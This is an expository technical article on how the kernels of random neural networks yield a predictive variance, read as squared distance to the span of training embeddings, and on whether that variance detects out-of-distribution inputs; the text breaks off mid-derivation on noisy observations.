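# Predictive variance from the kernels of random neural networks, and whether it detects out-of-distribution inputs

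## Kernels, Gaussian processes and unfamiliar inputs

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. Training sets the weights so that the outputs match known answers on example inputs, but the trained network returns an output for any input in the right format. A network trained to classify handwritten digits will assign a digit even to a picture of a shoe. This matters for a medical classifier, because a doctor could check an unfamiliar scan if something flagged it.

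Predictive variance is one candidate for flagging unfamiliar inputs. For each input, it measures how widely the possible answers still spread after the training data have ruled some of them out. This spread can come from a neural network with random, untrained weights. Predictive variance can be described in probability as the variance of a random function or, equivalently, in geometry as a squared distance.

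The more obvious place to look for a warning is the network's own confidence. A classifier usually ends in a softmax, a formula that turns class scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The largest of these numbers is taken as the classifier's confidence, but it is not a reliable probability that the answer is right. When Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

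Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU network becomes arbitrarily confident in one class when almost any input is scaled up far enough. ReLUs are units that pass positive values on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. A network built from them divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region the raw scores are linear functions of the input plus a constant. An input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the gaps between the raw scores keep growing, and the softmax drives the confidence in one class towards 100%. The theorem requires that no two classes share the same linear part in any region, which is a mild condition. It applies less directly to images, which can't be scaled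 up indefinitely because pixel values have a maximum. Even so, a detector that uses only the output of a ReLU network cannot catch these inputs.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A model can be unsure of its answer even when the input is familiar, because the outcome itself may be random. This is aleatoric uncertainty, while epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance about which function or model is right. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Even the best model of the coin can give only probabilities before the toss. Someone who knows no Swahili and has to guess whether *kichwa* means "head" or "tail" may be just as unsure, but could find out from a dictionary.

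Epistemic uncertainty is usually described as the kind that more data could reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty as the kind that more data could not. Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledge that "reducible" is imprecise, because a learner might collect more examples of the same sort or measure something new about each example, and the two can have different effects. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves a theorem to this effect by constructing a case in which no amount of data from the deployment distribution reduces the uncertainty, but a single observation obtained in a different way removes it. Researchers also disagree about what to measure. *Position* (2025), a critical review of the terminology, finds that some measure disagreement between models, some count the models that remain plausible, and others assess how well the training data support a prediction.

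For predictive variance, epistemic uncertainty can be defined narrowly as uncertainty about which function is right that more data could reduce, provided the data come from the right region. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, observe that plausible models may still disagree outside the region training inputs come from, even with infinitely many training inputs, because none fall there.

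### What counts as out-of-distribution

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is foreign to the source of the training inputs. Researchers have not agreed on a mathematical definition, as D'Angelo and Henning acknowledge. Their working definition counts an input as OOD if it is improbable under the distribution that produced the training inputs, or if it lies outside that distribution's support, which is the set of inputs the distribution can produce. This definition suits a variance computed from inputs because it does not involve labels.

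The boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs is unclear. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel grids, and a little noise is enough to move a photograph outside it, although few people would call the result unfamiliar. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) raises the related question of how much perturbation makes an image OOD.

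Other researchers define OOD by meaning. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, counts test inputs as OOD when their labels have shifted, typically because they belong to classes absent from training. It describes this as the mainstream definition. For a classifier trained only on cats, trucks and eight other classes, a dinosaur is therefore OOD, but a cat in thick fog is not, however rare fog was in the training images.

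### How researchers score a detector

A detector gives each input a score, and its user flags every input that scores above a threshold. With a low threshold, the user flags many ordinary inputs by mistake, and with a high one, the user misses OOD inputs. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers vary it over all values and plot the fraction of OOD inputs flagged against the fraction of ordinary inputs flagged. This plot is the receiver operating characteristic, and the area under it is the AUROC. The AUROC equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*). A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and below 0.5 the detector ranks ordinary inputs above OOD inputs more often than the reverse. Suppose three ordinary inputs score 1, 2 and 4, and two OOD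 inputs score 3 and 5. The OOD input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, about 0.83.

AUROC depends only on how a score ranks inputs, so a score can be badly wrong as a probability and still do well. For example, the digit classifier had 91% confidence in noise, but its confidence in real digits was mostly higher, and Hendrycks and Gimpel reached an AUROC of 0.90 by ranking inputs on confidence alone.

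The figure depends heavily on the choice of OOD inputs. With the same classifier and the same score, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured 0.99 against one type of noise and 0.85 against notMNIST, a set of letters in assorted typefaces. They measured 0.61 when they gave weblog text to a part-of-speech tagger for newspaper articles, and attributed this to the similarity between the two kinds of prose. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) similarly criticizes existing benchmarks because some are trivially easy and others include inputs that are practically undetectable.

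This sensitivity has a theoretical reason. If ordinary inputs have probability density p_id(x) and OOD inputs have density p_ood(x), the best possible score is the ratio p_ood(x)/p_id(x), since no other score catches more OOD inputs at a given rate of false alarms. A detector built from training data alone has no information about p_ood(x). Using a score that simply rises wherever training inputs are scarce amounts to guessing that OOD inputs are spread about evenly, which may be a poor guess.

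Paplhám and colleagues also conclude that detecting OOD inputs and estimating epistemic uncertainty are different problems, because the ratio contains nothing about the prediction task. They used regret, the error a model makes beyond that of the best possible predictor, as their standard for epistemic uncertainty, and estimated it on datasets where several people had labelled each item. They ranked fourteen methods, and the ranking by regret differed from the ranking by OOD detection. So although a high AUROC is good evidence that a score separates two particular sets of inputs, it is rather weak evidence that the score measures epistemic uncertainty.

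### Kernels, embeddings and the span

A kernel is a symmetric function k(x, x′) that measures the similarity of two inputs. It equals the inner product ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩, where the vector φ(x) is called the embedding of x. For arrows in a plane, the inner product of (a, b) and (c, d) is ac + bd. It is large when two long arrows point the same way and zero when they are perpendicular, and the inner product of an arrow with itself is its squared length. Embeddings may have thousands of coordinates, or infinitely many if they are functions, but the inner product still defines their lengths and the angles between them.

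A common example is the squared-exponential kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/γ²), where ‖x − x′‖ is the ordinary distance between the inputs and the bandwidth γ sets the scale. It equals 1 for identical inputs, 0.37 for inputs a distance γ apart and 0.02 at twice that distance. Hein and colleagues proved that a classifier built as a sum of these kernels, centred on the training inputs, assigns nearly equal confidence to every class far from the training data, unlike a ReLU network.

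We can use a kernel without writing down the embeddings. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, state the condition that a symmetric function k must meet to be a kernel. For any inputs x₁, …, xₙ and any real numbers c₁, …, cₙ, the sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs i, j must not be negative. A function computed from embeddings meets this condition because the sum is the squared length of c₁φ(x₁) + … + cₙφ(xₙ). For n training inputs, the values k(xᵢ, xⱼ) form the n-by-n kernel matrix K, which determines the lengths of the training embeddings and the angles between them.

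The span of a set of embeddings is the set of all their linear combinations. Suppose that embeddings are two-dimensional and that the only training input has the embedding (1, 0), so the span is the horizontal axis. If a test input has the embedding (3, 4), the nearest point on the axis is (3, 0). The leftover, (0, 4), has squared length 16 and is the part of the test embedding that the training input cannot account for.

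A second training input with embedding (2, 0) doesn't change the span, because (2, 0) is already on the axis. If its embedding is (1, 1) instead, the span becomes the whole plane, and (3, 4) is four times (1, 1) minus (1, 0). The leftover is then zero for every test input, including those with embeddings far longer than any in the training set. A test input can therefore lie in the span without being close to any training input. With more coordinates, the training embeddings usually leave part of the space outside their span, and the kernel determines how much and in which directions.

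### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions f whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A mean function, often zero, and a kernel k specify the process completely, where k(x, x′) is the covariance between f(x) and f(x′). Under the squared-exponential kernel, f takes nearly equal values at neighbouring inputs and nearly independent values at distant inputs, so draws look like smooth, wandering curves. Before any data arrive, the variance of f(x) is k(x, x).

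Conditioning on data keeps only the functions that agree with the data. If many random curves are drawn on a sheet of paper with a pin at each training point, conditioning keeps the curves that pass through every pin. The remaining curves meet at the pins, spread apart between them and vary as widely as before far away. Their variance at a test input is the posterior variance. For the squared-exponential kernel, whose variance starts at 1 everywhere, a single exact observation reduces the variance to 0 at the observed input, to 0.39 at a distance of γ/2 and to 0.86 at a distance of γ. At 2γ the reduction is less than a thousandth. If the observations are noisy, the curves only have to pass near the pins, so some variance remains even at the training inputs.

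With this kernel, the posterior variance is low near the data and high elsewhere, so it looks like a natural OOD score. D'Angelo and Henning doubt that the same holds for the kernels of common neural networks.

For a fixed kernel, the reduction in variance depends on where the training inputs lie but not on the outputs observed there. Kanagawa and colleagues trace this to the assumption that the kernel is right for the problem. In practice the kernel is usually wrong, and the variance can then be too large or too small, so they advise adapting the kernel to the observed outputs. Because the variance doesn't depend on the outputs, it will also be low for images of a new class if their embeddings are close to those of the old classes, and a benchmark that defines OOD by class will count each of these images as a miss.

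Without noise, the posterior variance at a test input is exactly the squared length of the part of its feature vector that lies outside the span of the training inputs' feature vectors. Kanagawa and colleagues illustrate this with two training points, whose feature vectors span a plane. The variance at a test input is then the squared distance from its feature vector to that plane.

A neural network with random weights gives every input an embedding, which is the function that maps each setting of the weights to the network's output on that input. The embeddings of the training inputs span a subspace. If a test input's embedding lies in this subspace, the training outputs determine the network's output on the test input. Otherwise, the part of the embedding outside the subspace measures how much of that output the training data leave undetermined.

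## How random weights define a kernel

Let f_w(x) be the output of a network with weights w on input x. Before training, each weight is a random number, typically drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. The architecture (how the units connect) and the weight distribution p(w) together determine a kernel, which does not depend on training data.

### The embedding and its kernel

The embedding φ(x) is the function w → f_w(x). In a table of outputs with one row for each setting of the weights and one column for each input, each row lists one network's outputs on all inputs, and each column is the embedding of one input.

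Suppose a tiny network has one weight w, which equals 1 or −1 with equal probability, and outputs max(0, wx). Its table has two rows, one for each value of w. The input 2 produces the output 2 if w = 1 and 0 if w = −1, so its embedding is (2, 0). Similarly, the embedding of 5 is (5, 0) and that of −3 is (0, 3).

With continuous weights the table has infinitely many rows, and the embedding is a function instead of a short list. The inner product multiplies two columns row by row and averages the products, with each row weighted by its probability:

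k(x, x′) = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩ = E_w[f_w(x) f_w(x′)] = ∫ f_w(x) f_w(x′) p(w) dw

Here E_w is the average over weights drawn from p(w). In the tiny network, k(2, 5) is half of 2 × 5, which is 5, and k(2, −3) is 0. The squared length of an embedding, k(x, x), is the average squared output. It must be finite, so the embedding must be a square-integrable function under p(w).

This k meets the condition for a kernel, because the sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs, which must not be negative, equals

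E_w[(c₁f_w(x₁) + … + cₙf_w(xₙ))²]

an average of squares. So k is positive semidefinite, the standard term for this condition, whatever the number of units, the activation function or the shape of p(w).

A kernel mean embedding differs from the embedding φ(x) of a single input. It represents a whole probability distribution over inputs by one vector, the average of φ(x) over inputs x drawn from that distribution. Statisticians compare two distributions by the distance between their mean embeddings, which is called the maximum mean discrepancy. The network kernel involves an average over weights instead of inputs, and each input keeps its own embedding.

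### One hidden layer, at any width

Many results about these kernels concern very wide networks, but the kernel itself exists at any width. Consider a network with one hidden layer of H units:

f_w(x) = b + v₁g(u₁·x) + … + v_H g(u_H·x)

The vector u_j holds the weights from the input to hidden unit j, g is the activation function (such as the ReLU), v_j is the weight from unit j to the output, and b is a constant called the bias. The weights and bias are random and independent, and the u_j share one distribution. The bias has mean zero and variance σ_b². Each v_j has mean zero and variance σ_w²/H, so that adding units does not increase the output's variance.

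In the product f_w(x)f_w(x′), every term that multiplies contributions from two different hidden units averages to zero. The H remaining terms are equal on average, which leaves

k(x, x′) = σ_b² + H · (σ_w²/H) · E_u[g(u·x) g(u·x′)]

and H cancels. This is the calculation of Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks*, and it shows that a network with one hidden unit has the same kernel as a network with a million. The average output is zero, so k is also the covariance of the outputs.

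The full distribution of the outputs does change with width. A ReLU unit with no bias outputs exactly zero for half of all weight settings, so a network with H such units outputs exactly zero with probability 1/2^H. A Gaussian variable with positive variance has zero probability of being exactly zero, so no finite network of this kind is a Gaussian process.

The squared distance to the span depends only on k, so it is meaningful at any width, but it equals a posterior variance only if the outputs are jointly Gaussian. In the tiny network, the embedding of −3 is perpendicular to the embedding of 2, so the nearest point in the span is the origin and the squared distance is half of 3², or 4.5. But an output of 2 on input 2 implies that w = 1 and that the output on −3 is 0, which leaves no variance. The two outputs determine each other even though their inner product is zero, whereas jointly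 Gaussian outputs with zero covariance are independent.

### Why wide networks are Gaussian

Radford Neal gave the argument for one hidden layer in the 1990s. For two inputs x and x′, hidden unit j adds the pair (v_j g(u_j·x), v_j g(u_j·x′)) to the pair of outputs. The pairs from different units are independent and have the same distribution, and each becomes small as H grows. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many such pairs is approximately jointly Gaussian. The same holds for any finite number of inputs, so the limit is a Gaussian process. Its covariance is called the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel.

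The theorem requires finite variance and independent units. If the contributions have infinite variance, the limit can be a different kind of random function. E_w[f_w(x)²] may also not exist, and then there is no kernel of this form. Williams points out that independence fails if the variance of the v_j is random, because all units then share it.

Williams expects the gap between a network with H hidden units and the Gaussian process to shrink in proportion to 1/√H, based on the central limit theorem. He compared the predictions of finite networks with a single input and sigmoid-shaped activations to those of the matching Gaussian process. The networks generally needed hundreds of hidden units to perform similarly to the Gaussian process, although ten were sometimes enough.

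### Deeper networks

The argument doesn't apply directly to a second hidden layer, because the units in that layer all receive the outputs of the same random first layer. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) solves this by taking the layers to infinite width one at a time. Once the first layer is infinitely wide, the signals that enter the second-layer units are independent draws from a Gaussian process. The central limit theorem then applies to the second layer, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer in turn.

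This yields a recipe for the kernel of a network of any depth. For inputs with d coordinates, and with the weights into the first layer scaled to variance σ_w²/d, the recipe starts from

k₀(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² (x·x′)/d

Each hidden layer then turns the previous kernel, k_prev, into a new one:

k_next(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[g(z) g(z′)]

The pair (z, z′) is Gaussian with mean zero, variances k_prev(x, x) and k_prev(x′, x′), and covariance k_prev(x, x′). The new kernel value therefore depends only on these three values of the previous kernel, however many weights the network has.

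In a real network every layer has finite width, so the signals that enter the second layer are only approximately Gaussian, and the error could in principle carry through to the layers above. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) proves that the network still converges to a Gaussian process when all the layers widen together, possibly at different rates. Units in the same layer are exchangeable, though not independent: swapping any of them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The proof therefore uses a version of the central limit theorem for exchangeable variables. It requires Gaussian weights and a continuous activation that grows no faster than linearly, a condition that the ReLU and most common activations meet. The result holds for any countable set of inputs, and so for any dataset.

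With two or more hidden layers, k also depends on width, because the signals used to average g(z)g(z′) are not exactly Gaussian. The recipe gives k in the infinite-width limit. To test how close finite networks come to this limit, Matthews and colleagues evaluated 2,000 random ReLU networks on ten inputs and used the maximum mean discrepancy to compare the outputs with 2,000 draws from the limiting Gaussian process. The discrepancy fell as the networks widened and, at equal width, was larger for deeper networks.

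They also compared finite networks with the Gaussian process after conditioning both on data, which is more directly relevant to predictive variance. The finite networks had three hidden layers of 50 units each. Their predictions nearly matched those of the Gaussian process on five of six small datasets. On the sixth, about the resistance of yacht hulls, the predictions differed, and the finite network's were better. For one dataset of 100 points, the finite network took 44 hours on ten processor cores, while the Gaussian process took seconds.

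Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, likewise found that the uncertainty of moderately wide networks resembled that of infinitely wide ones on a two-dimensional problem. All these problems had few input coordinates. The yacht data had the most in the comparison by Matthews and colleagues, with six. The agreement may not be as close for networks that take images.

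### The ReLU kernel

For ReLU units the average has an exact formula, which we can derive from a picture in the plane. Take one hidden layer without biases, σ_w² = 1, and input weights u whose coordinates are independent Gaussians with variance 1. The kernel is then

k(x, x′) = E_u[max(0, u·x) max(0, u·x′)]

Only the part of u in the plane through x and x′ affects the two inner products. Within that plane, u points in a uniformly random direction, and its squared length averages 2. The product is positive only when u lies within 90 degrees of both inputs. If θ is the angle between the inputs, measured in radians, these directions form an arc of width π − θ. Let α be the angle from x to u. The product is then |x||x′| cos α cos(α − θ) times the squared length of u, where |x| is the length of x. Integrating over the arc gives

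k(x, x′) = |x||x′| (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / (2π)

For two inputs of length 1 pointing the same way, θ = 0 and k = 0.5. A linear unit would give 1, but the ReLU sets half of the outputs to zero. At 90 degrees, k = 1/(2π), about 0.159. At 180 degrees, k = 0, because u·x and u·x′ have opposite signs and the ReLU always sets one of them to zero.

The embeddings of opposite inputs are therefore perpendicular, not opposite. By contrast, Williams derived a kernel for the error function, a sigmoid-shaped activation, that is close to 1 − 2θ/π for long inputs, apart from the scale and bias terms. Its value is near −1 for opposite inputs, so a network's output on one nearly determines its output on the other. D'Angelo and Henning note that cosine activations lead to a kernel similar to the squared-exponential.

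The ReLU formula comes from Cho and Saul, in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*. They include an extra factor of 2 in the definition, so their version has π in the denominator and gives k(x, x) = |x|². They also derived the recursion for deep ReLU networks, by applying the map from inputs to embeddings repeatedly to its own output. Matthews and colleagues object that this is not a legitimate operation, since an embedding may have infinitely many coordinates and the map accepts only inputs of the original size. The recursion is nevertheless correct. With the bias and weight variances included, it reads

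k_next(x, x′) = σ_b² + (σ_w²/2π) √(k_prev(x, x) k_prev(x′, x′)) (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)

where θ is now the angle between the two embeddings under the previous kernel, so that cos θ = k_prev(x, x′)/√(k_prev(x, x) k_prev(x′, x′)).

Repeating this step brings embeddings closer together. The table shows the effect on three pairs of inputs to a ReLU network without biases. The last three columns give the cosine of the angle between the embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

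| Angle between inputs | k for unit inputs, one hidden layer | Cosine after one hidden layer | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90° | 0.159 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

In the limit of infinitely many ReLU layers, every pair of embeddings points the same way. Lee and colleagues describe two outcomes for tanh, another S-shaped activation. If the biases dominate, all inputs become alike with depth, much as with the ReLU. If the weights dominate, even similar inputs become less alike until every pair of distinct inputs has the same similarity. In both cases, a very deep kernel retains almost no information about which inputs were originally close. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy on images was highest near the boundary between the two regimes, where depth erases this information most slowly. The depth and the variances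 σ_w² and σ_b² therefore influence which inputs end up far from the span, even before anyone chooses a training set.

### Estimating a kernel by sampling networks

Many architectures have no such formula. Since k is an average over weights, we can estimate it by drawing S weight settings w₁, …, w_S from p(w), running each network on both inputs and averaging the products:

k̂(x, x′) = (1/S) [f_{w₁}(x) f_{w₁}(x′) + … + f_{w_S}(x) f_{w_S}(x′)]

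This Monte Carlo estimate keeps S random rows of the infinite table. The embedding of x becomes the list of S outputs (f_{w₁}(x), …, f_{w_S}(x)), divided by √S. The estimate is the inner product of two such lists, so it is always positive semidefinite. Its average equals the kernel for networks of the sampled width, and its typical error is proportional to 1/√S.

Suppose we estimate the kernel value for perpendicular unit inputs, 0.159, using wide one-layer ReLU networks scaled as in the derivation above. With 1,000 networks the typical error is about 0.017, roughly a tenth of the value. Reducing it to 0.0017 takes 100,000 networks. With S networks, each input is also represented by a list of only S outputs, so S training inputs can be enough to span the whole S-dimensional space. Every test input then appears to lie in the span, even if its true embedding is far outside it.

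With a single hidden layer, the kernel can be estimated with less computation from the hidden units of one network. Each unit has its own independent sample of u, so the average of g(u_j·x)g(u_j·x′) over the units estimates E_u[g(u·x)g(u·x′)]. Cho and Saul describe their kernel as the limit of this average as the number of units grows. In the same example, the estimate from one network with 1,000 hidden units has a typical error of about 0.015, slightly smaller than the error from the outputs of 1,000 separate networks. In deeper networks, the units in the last hidden layer all depend on the same lower layers, so adding units only to that layer doesn't remove all the error.

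For fully connected networks in the infinite-width limit, we can also estimate the kernel one layer at a time, because each step of the recursion averages over only two Gaussian variables, z and z′. Henning and colleagues estimate this average by Monte Carlo for tanh and sigmoid units. Lee and colleagues instead rescale all inputs to the same length, compute the average numerically on a grid of variances and correlations, and interpolate between the grid points. Their method has no sampling noise, and computing the kernel usually takes less time than solving the Gaussian process equations afterwards.

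### What the fixed kernel leaves out

Training adjusts a network's hidden units to the task. For example, a network that learns to tell cats from dogs may develop units that respond to ears and ignore the background. The NNGP kernel is fixed before training, so the embeddings don't depend on the labels. Matthews and colleagues recall the physicist David MacKay's 2002 remark that networks lose the ability to learn hidden features when they become Gaussian processes. Users can still tune the depth, σ_w² and σ_b² to the data, but Matthews and colleagues doubt that so few settings could replace learned features. Training all the weights of a very wide network involves a different kernel, the neural tangent kernel.

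How this affects accuracy depends on the comparison. Lee and colleagues tested both approaches on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With 45,000 training images, their best ReLU kernel classified 55.7% of test images correctly and their best trained ReLU network 53.1%. On MNIST the two were almost level, at 98.8% and 98.6%. The trained networks were fully connected, with every unit in a layer receiving signals from every unit in the layer below, so they made no use of the layout of an image. The kernel's predictive variance also tracked its errors closely when averaged over groups of 100 test images. But these images came from the same source as the training images, so the result doesn't show whether the variance detects out-of-distribution inputs.

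The kernel has the same limitation. For a fully connected network with the Gaussian weights used here, k(x, x′) depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them. Scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way would change neither these quantities nor any distance to the span. An architecture that processes neighbouring pixels together defines a different f_w and therefore a different kernel, but its random weights still contain no information about which visual differences matter for the labels.

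## Variance as squared distance to the span of the training data

We need only kernel values to compute the squared distance from a test input's embedding to the span of the training embeddings, whether these values come from a formula or from sampled networks.

A one-dimensional example with two training inputs is enough to show every step. The training inputs are 0 and 2, and the test inputs are 1, 3 and 10. The kernel is k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2), the squared-exponential (or Gaussian) kernel with γ² = 2.

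### The nearest point in the span

Every point in the span has the form a₁φ(x₁) + … + aₙφ(xₙ). Write a for the column of coefficients and k(x), with a single argument, for the column of kernel values k(x₁, x), …, k(xₙ, x). Multiplying out the squared distance from φ(x) to such a point gives

‖φ(x) − Σ aᵢφ(xᵢ)‖² = k(x, x) − 2aᵀk(x) + aᵀKa

where aᵀ is the same column written as a row, so that aᵀk(x) is the sum of the products aᵢk(xᵢ, x). The right-hand side contains no embeddings, only kernel values.

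To find the smallest distance, set the derivative with respect to each coefficient to zero. This gives Ka = k(x). Row i of this equation is the condition that the leftover, φ(x) minus the nearest point, is perpendicular to φ(xᵢ). If K is invertible, the solution is a = K⁻¹k(x), and any other choice a + b increases the squared distance by bᵀKb, which is never negative. Substituting the solution gives the minimum:

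v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹k(x)

The first term is the squared length of the test embedding, and the second is the squared length of its projection onto the span. By Pythagoras' theorem, their difference, v(x), is the squared distance from the embedding to the span.

In the example, K has 1 on the diagonal and k(0, 2) = e⁻² ≈ 0.135 off it.

| Test input x | k(0, x) | k(2, x) | Coefficient of φ(0) | Coefficient of φ(2) | v(x) |
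|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.607 | 0.534 | 0.534 | 0.352 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.607 | −0.072 | 0.616 | 0.627 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

For the test input 3, the coefficient of φ(0) is negative because φ(2) overlaps slightly with φ(0). The inner product of 0.616 φ(2) with φ(0) is 0.083, while that of φ(3) with φ(0) is only 0.011, and subtracting a little of φ(0) removes the excess. For the test input 10, both kernel values are below 10⁻¹³, so φ(10) is practically perpendicular to the span, and its squared distance to the span is practically its full squared length of 1.

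K is not invertible when one training embedding is a linear combination of the others, for instance when the same input occurs twice. The distance is still well defined because it depends only on the span. To compute it, we can drop redundant inputs until the remaining embeddings are linearly independent, which leaves the span unchanged, and then apply the formula.

Kanagawa and Hennig (2019) point out in *Convergence Guarantees for Adaptive Bayesian Quadrature Methods* that multiplying the embedding of every input x by a positive number q(x) leaves the span unchanged and multiplies the squared distance v(x) by q(x)². Choosing q(x) = 1/√k(x, x) gives every embedding length 1, and the squared distance is then the share of the original squared length that lies outside the span. This share is between 0 and 1, which makes it easier to compare inputs whose embeddings differ greatly in length.

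### Conditioning splits the function value in two

The same v(x) is the noise-free posterior variance of a Gaussian process. Kanagawa and colleagues prove this in their 2025 monograph by translating the geometry into random variables. Let F be a Gaussian process with mean zero and kernel k. The covariance of F(x) and F(x′) equals the inner product of φ(x) and φ(x′), so perpendicular embeddings correspond to uncorrelated function values. With the coefficients a = K⁻¹k(x), write

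F(x) = a₁F(x₁) + … + aₙF(xₙ) + R

The remainder R corresponds to the leftover, so it is uncorrelated with every F(xᵢ). Because all these variables are jointly Gaussian, R is also independent of the F(xᵢ). Observing the outputs y₁, …, yₙ therefore fixes the sum and gives no information about R. The posterior mean is a₁y₁ + … + aₙyₙ, and the posterior variance is the variance of R, which is v(x).

Suppose the outputs at 0 and 2 are both 1. The posterior mean at 3 is then 0.54, and the standard deviation is √0.627 ≈ 0.79. If the output at 2 is −1 instead, the mean moves to −0.69 but the standard deviation remains 0.79.

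### Predicting one network output from others

For a random network, we can interpret the squared distance without assuming that anything is Gaussian. The inner product of two embeddings is the average product of outputs over random weights, so

‖φ(x) − Σ aᵢφ(xᵢ)‖² = E_w[(f_w(x) − Σ aᵢf_w(xᵢ))²]

The right-hand side is the mean squared error of predicting a random network's output at x with a weighted sum of its outputs at the training inputs. The coefficients K⁻¹k(x) minimize this error, and v(x) is the minimum.

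We can test this without a kernel formula by drawing many networks, recording each one's outputs at 0, 2 and 3, and using least squares to fit the output at 3 as a weighted sum of the other two. If the networks have the Gaussian kernel, the average squared error will be close to 0.627. Always predicting zero would give an average squared error of 1, so the outputs at 0 and 2 account for about 37% of the variation at 3.

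A nonlinear function of the training outputs may predict f_w(x) better than any weighted sum of them. The best predictor is the conditional mean of f_w(x) given the training outputs, and its mean squared error is the conditional variance averaged over networks. For a network of finite width, v(x) is therefore an upper bound on this average conditional variance. The bound can be loose, as in the earlier example of the network with one weight. If the outputs are jointly Gaussian, the conditional mean is itself a weighted sum, so v(x) equals the average conditional variance.

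### The largest possible interpolation error

We can also avoid using randomness. Every vector h in the embedding space defines a function f(x) = ⟨h, φ(x)⟩. The norm of f, written ‖f‖, is the length of h, or of the shortest such vector if several define the same function. For the Gaussian kernel, functions with a small norm are smooth and not too large.

Suppose someone picks a function f of norm at most 1 and reveals its values at the training inputs. If we predict f(x) by a₁f(x₁) + … + aₙf(xₙ), with the same coefficients as before, the error is

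f(x) − Σ aᵢf(xᵢ) = ⟨h, φ(x) − Σ aᵢφ(xᵢ)⟩

The error is largest when h has length 1 and points in the direction of the leftover, and it then equals the leftover's length, √v(x). At x = 1 in the example, the function with the largest error is a smooth bump that is zero at 0 and 2 and reaches 0.593 at 1. Interpolating between the two zeros predicts zero at 1, so the error is 0.593, the square root of v(1) = 0.352.

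For a function of any other norm, the limit grows in proportion:

|f(x) − Σ aᵢf(xᵢ)| ≤ ‖f‖ √v(x)

Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* that, to the best of their knowledge, the worst-case interpretation was new. The inequality itself is older, and the 2025 monograph notes that it is a well-known result in interpolation, where √v(x) is called the power function.

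The inequality guarantees a bound on the error only if a limit on ‖f‖ is known, and training data alone do not provide one. It also does not generally apply to draws from the Gaussian process. When the embedding space has infinitely many dimensions, as it does for the Gaussian kernel, a draw has a finite norm with probability zero. Draws are rougher than the functions the guarantee covers. A function of norm 1 always lies within √v(x) of its interpolation, while a draw from the posterior has about a 68% probability of lying within one standard deviation of the mean at any given input.

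### The same inputs with a linear kernel

If we replace the Gaussian kernel with k(x, x′) = 1 + xx′ and keep the training inputs 0 and 2, the embedding of x is (1, x). This kernel is that of the random line f_w(x) = w₀ + w₁x, a network with a bias and a single linear unit, where w₀ and w₁ are independent with mean zero and variance 1.

The training embeddings are (1, 0) and (1, 2), which span the whole plane. For any x, the embedding (1, x) equals 1 − x/2 times (1, 0) plus x/2 times (1, 2). At x = 10, for example, −4 times (1, 0) plus 5 times (1, 2) is (1, 10). The noise-free variance is therefore 0 at every input, however far it is from the training data.

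Each interpretation gives the same result. A random line is determined by its values at two points, so its outputs at 0 and 2 determine its output at 10. Similarly, the functions with finite norm are now exactly the straight lines, and two points are enough to recover a line without error. With the Gaussian kernel, the functions can bend anywhere, so their values at 0 and 2 place almost no constraint on the value at 10.

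A variance of zero therefore guarantees the prediction only if the kernel allows the true function. Otherwise, the prediction can be badly wrong. For example, if the kernel allows only straight lines and the true function is x², the training outputs are 0 at input 0 and 4 at input 2. The line through these points predicts 20 at input 10, where the true value is 100, and the variance is still zero.

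Kanagawa and Hennig encounter the same situation in numerical integration. They study methods that choose input points one at a time, favouring points where the current variance is high, and prove that either K remains invertible as points accumulate or the variance is zero everywhere at some stage. A point with positive variance has an embedding outside the current span, so adding it cannot make K singular. With the linear kernel, no point has positive variance once 0 and 2 are included.

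### Noisy observations

Suppose each observed output is yᵢ = F(xᵢ) + ξᵢ, where the noise terms ξᵢ are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance σ². Using a weighted sum of the yᵢ to predict F(x) now has two sources of error. One is the mismatch between φ(x) and the corresponding sum of training embeddings, as before. The other is the noise that the weights carry into the prediction, whose variance is σ²(a₁² + … + aₙ²) = σ²|a|². The mean squared error is the sum:

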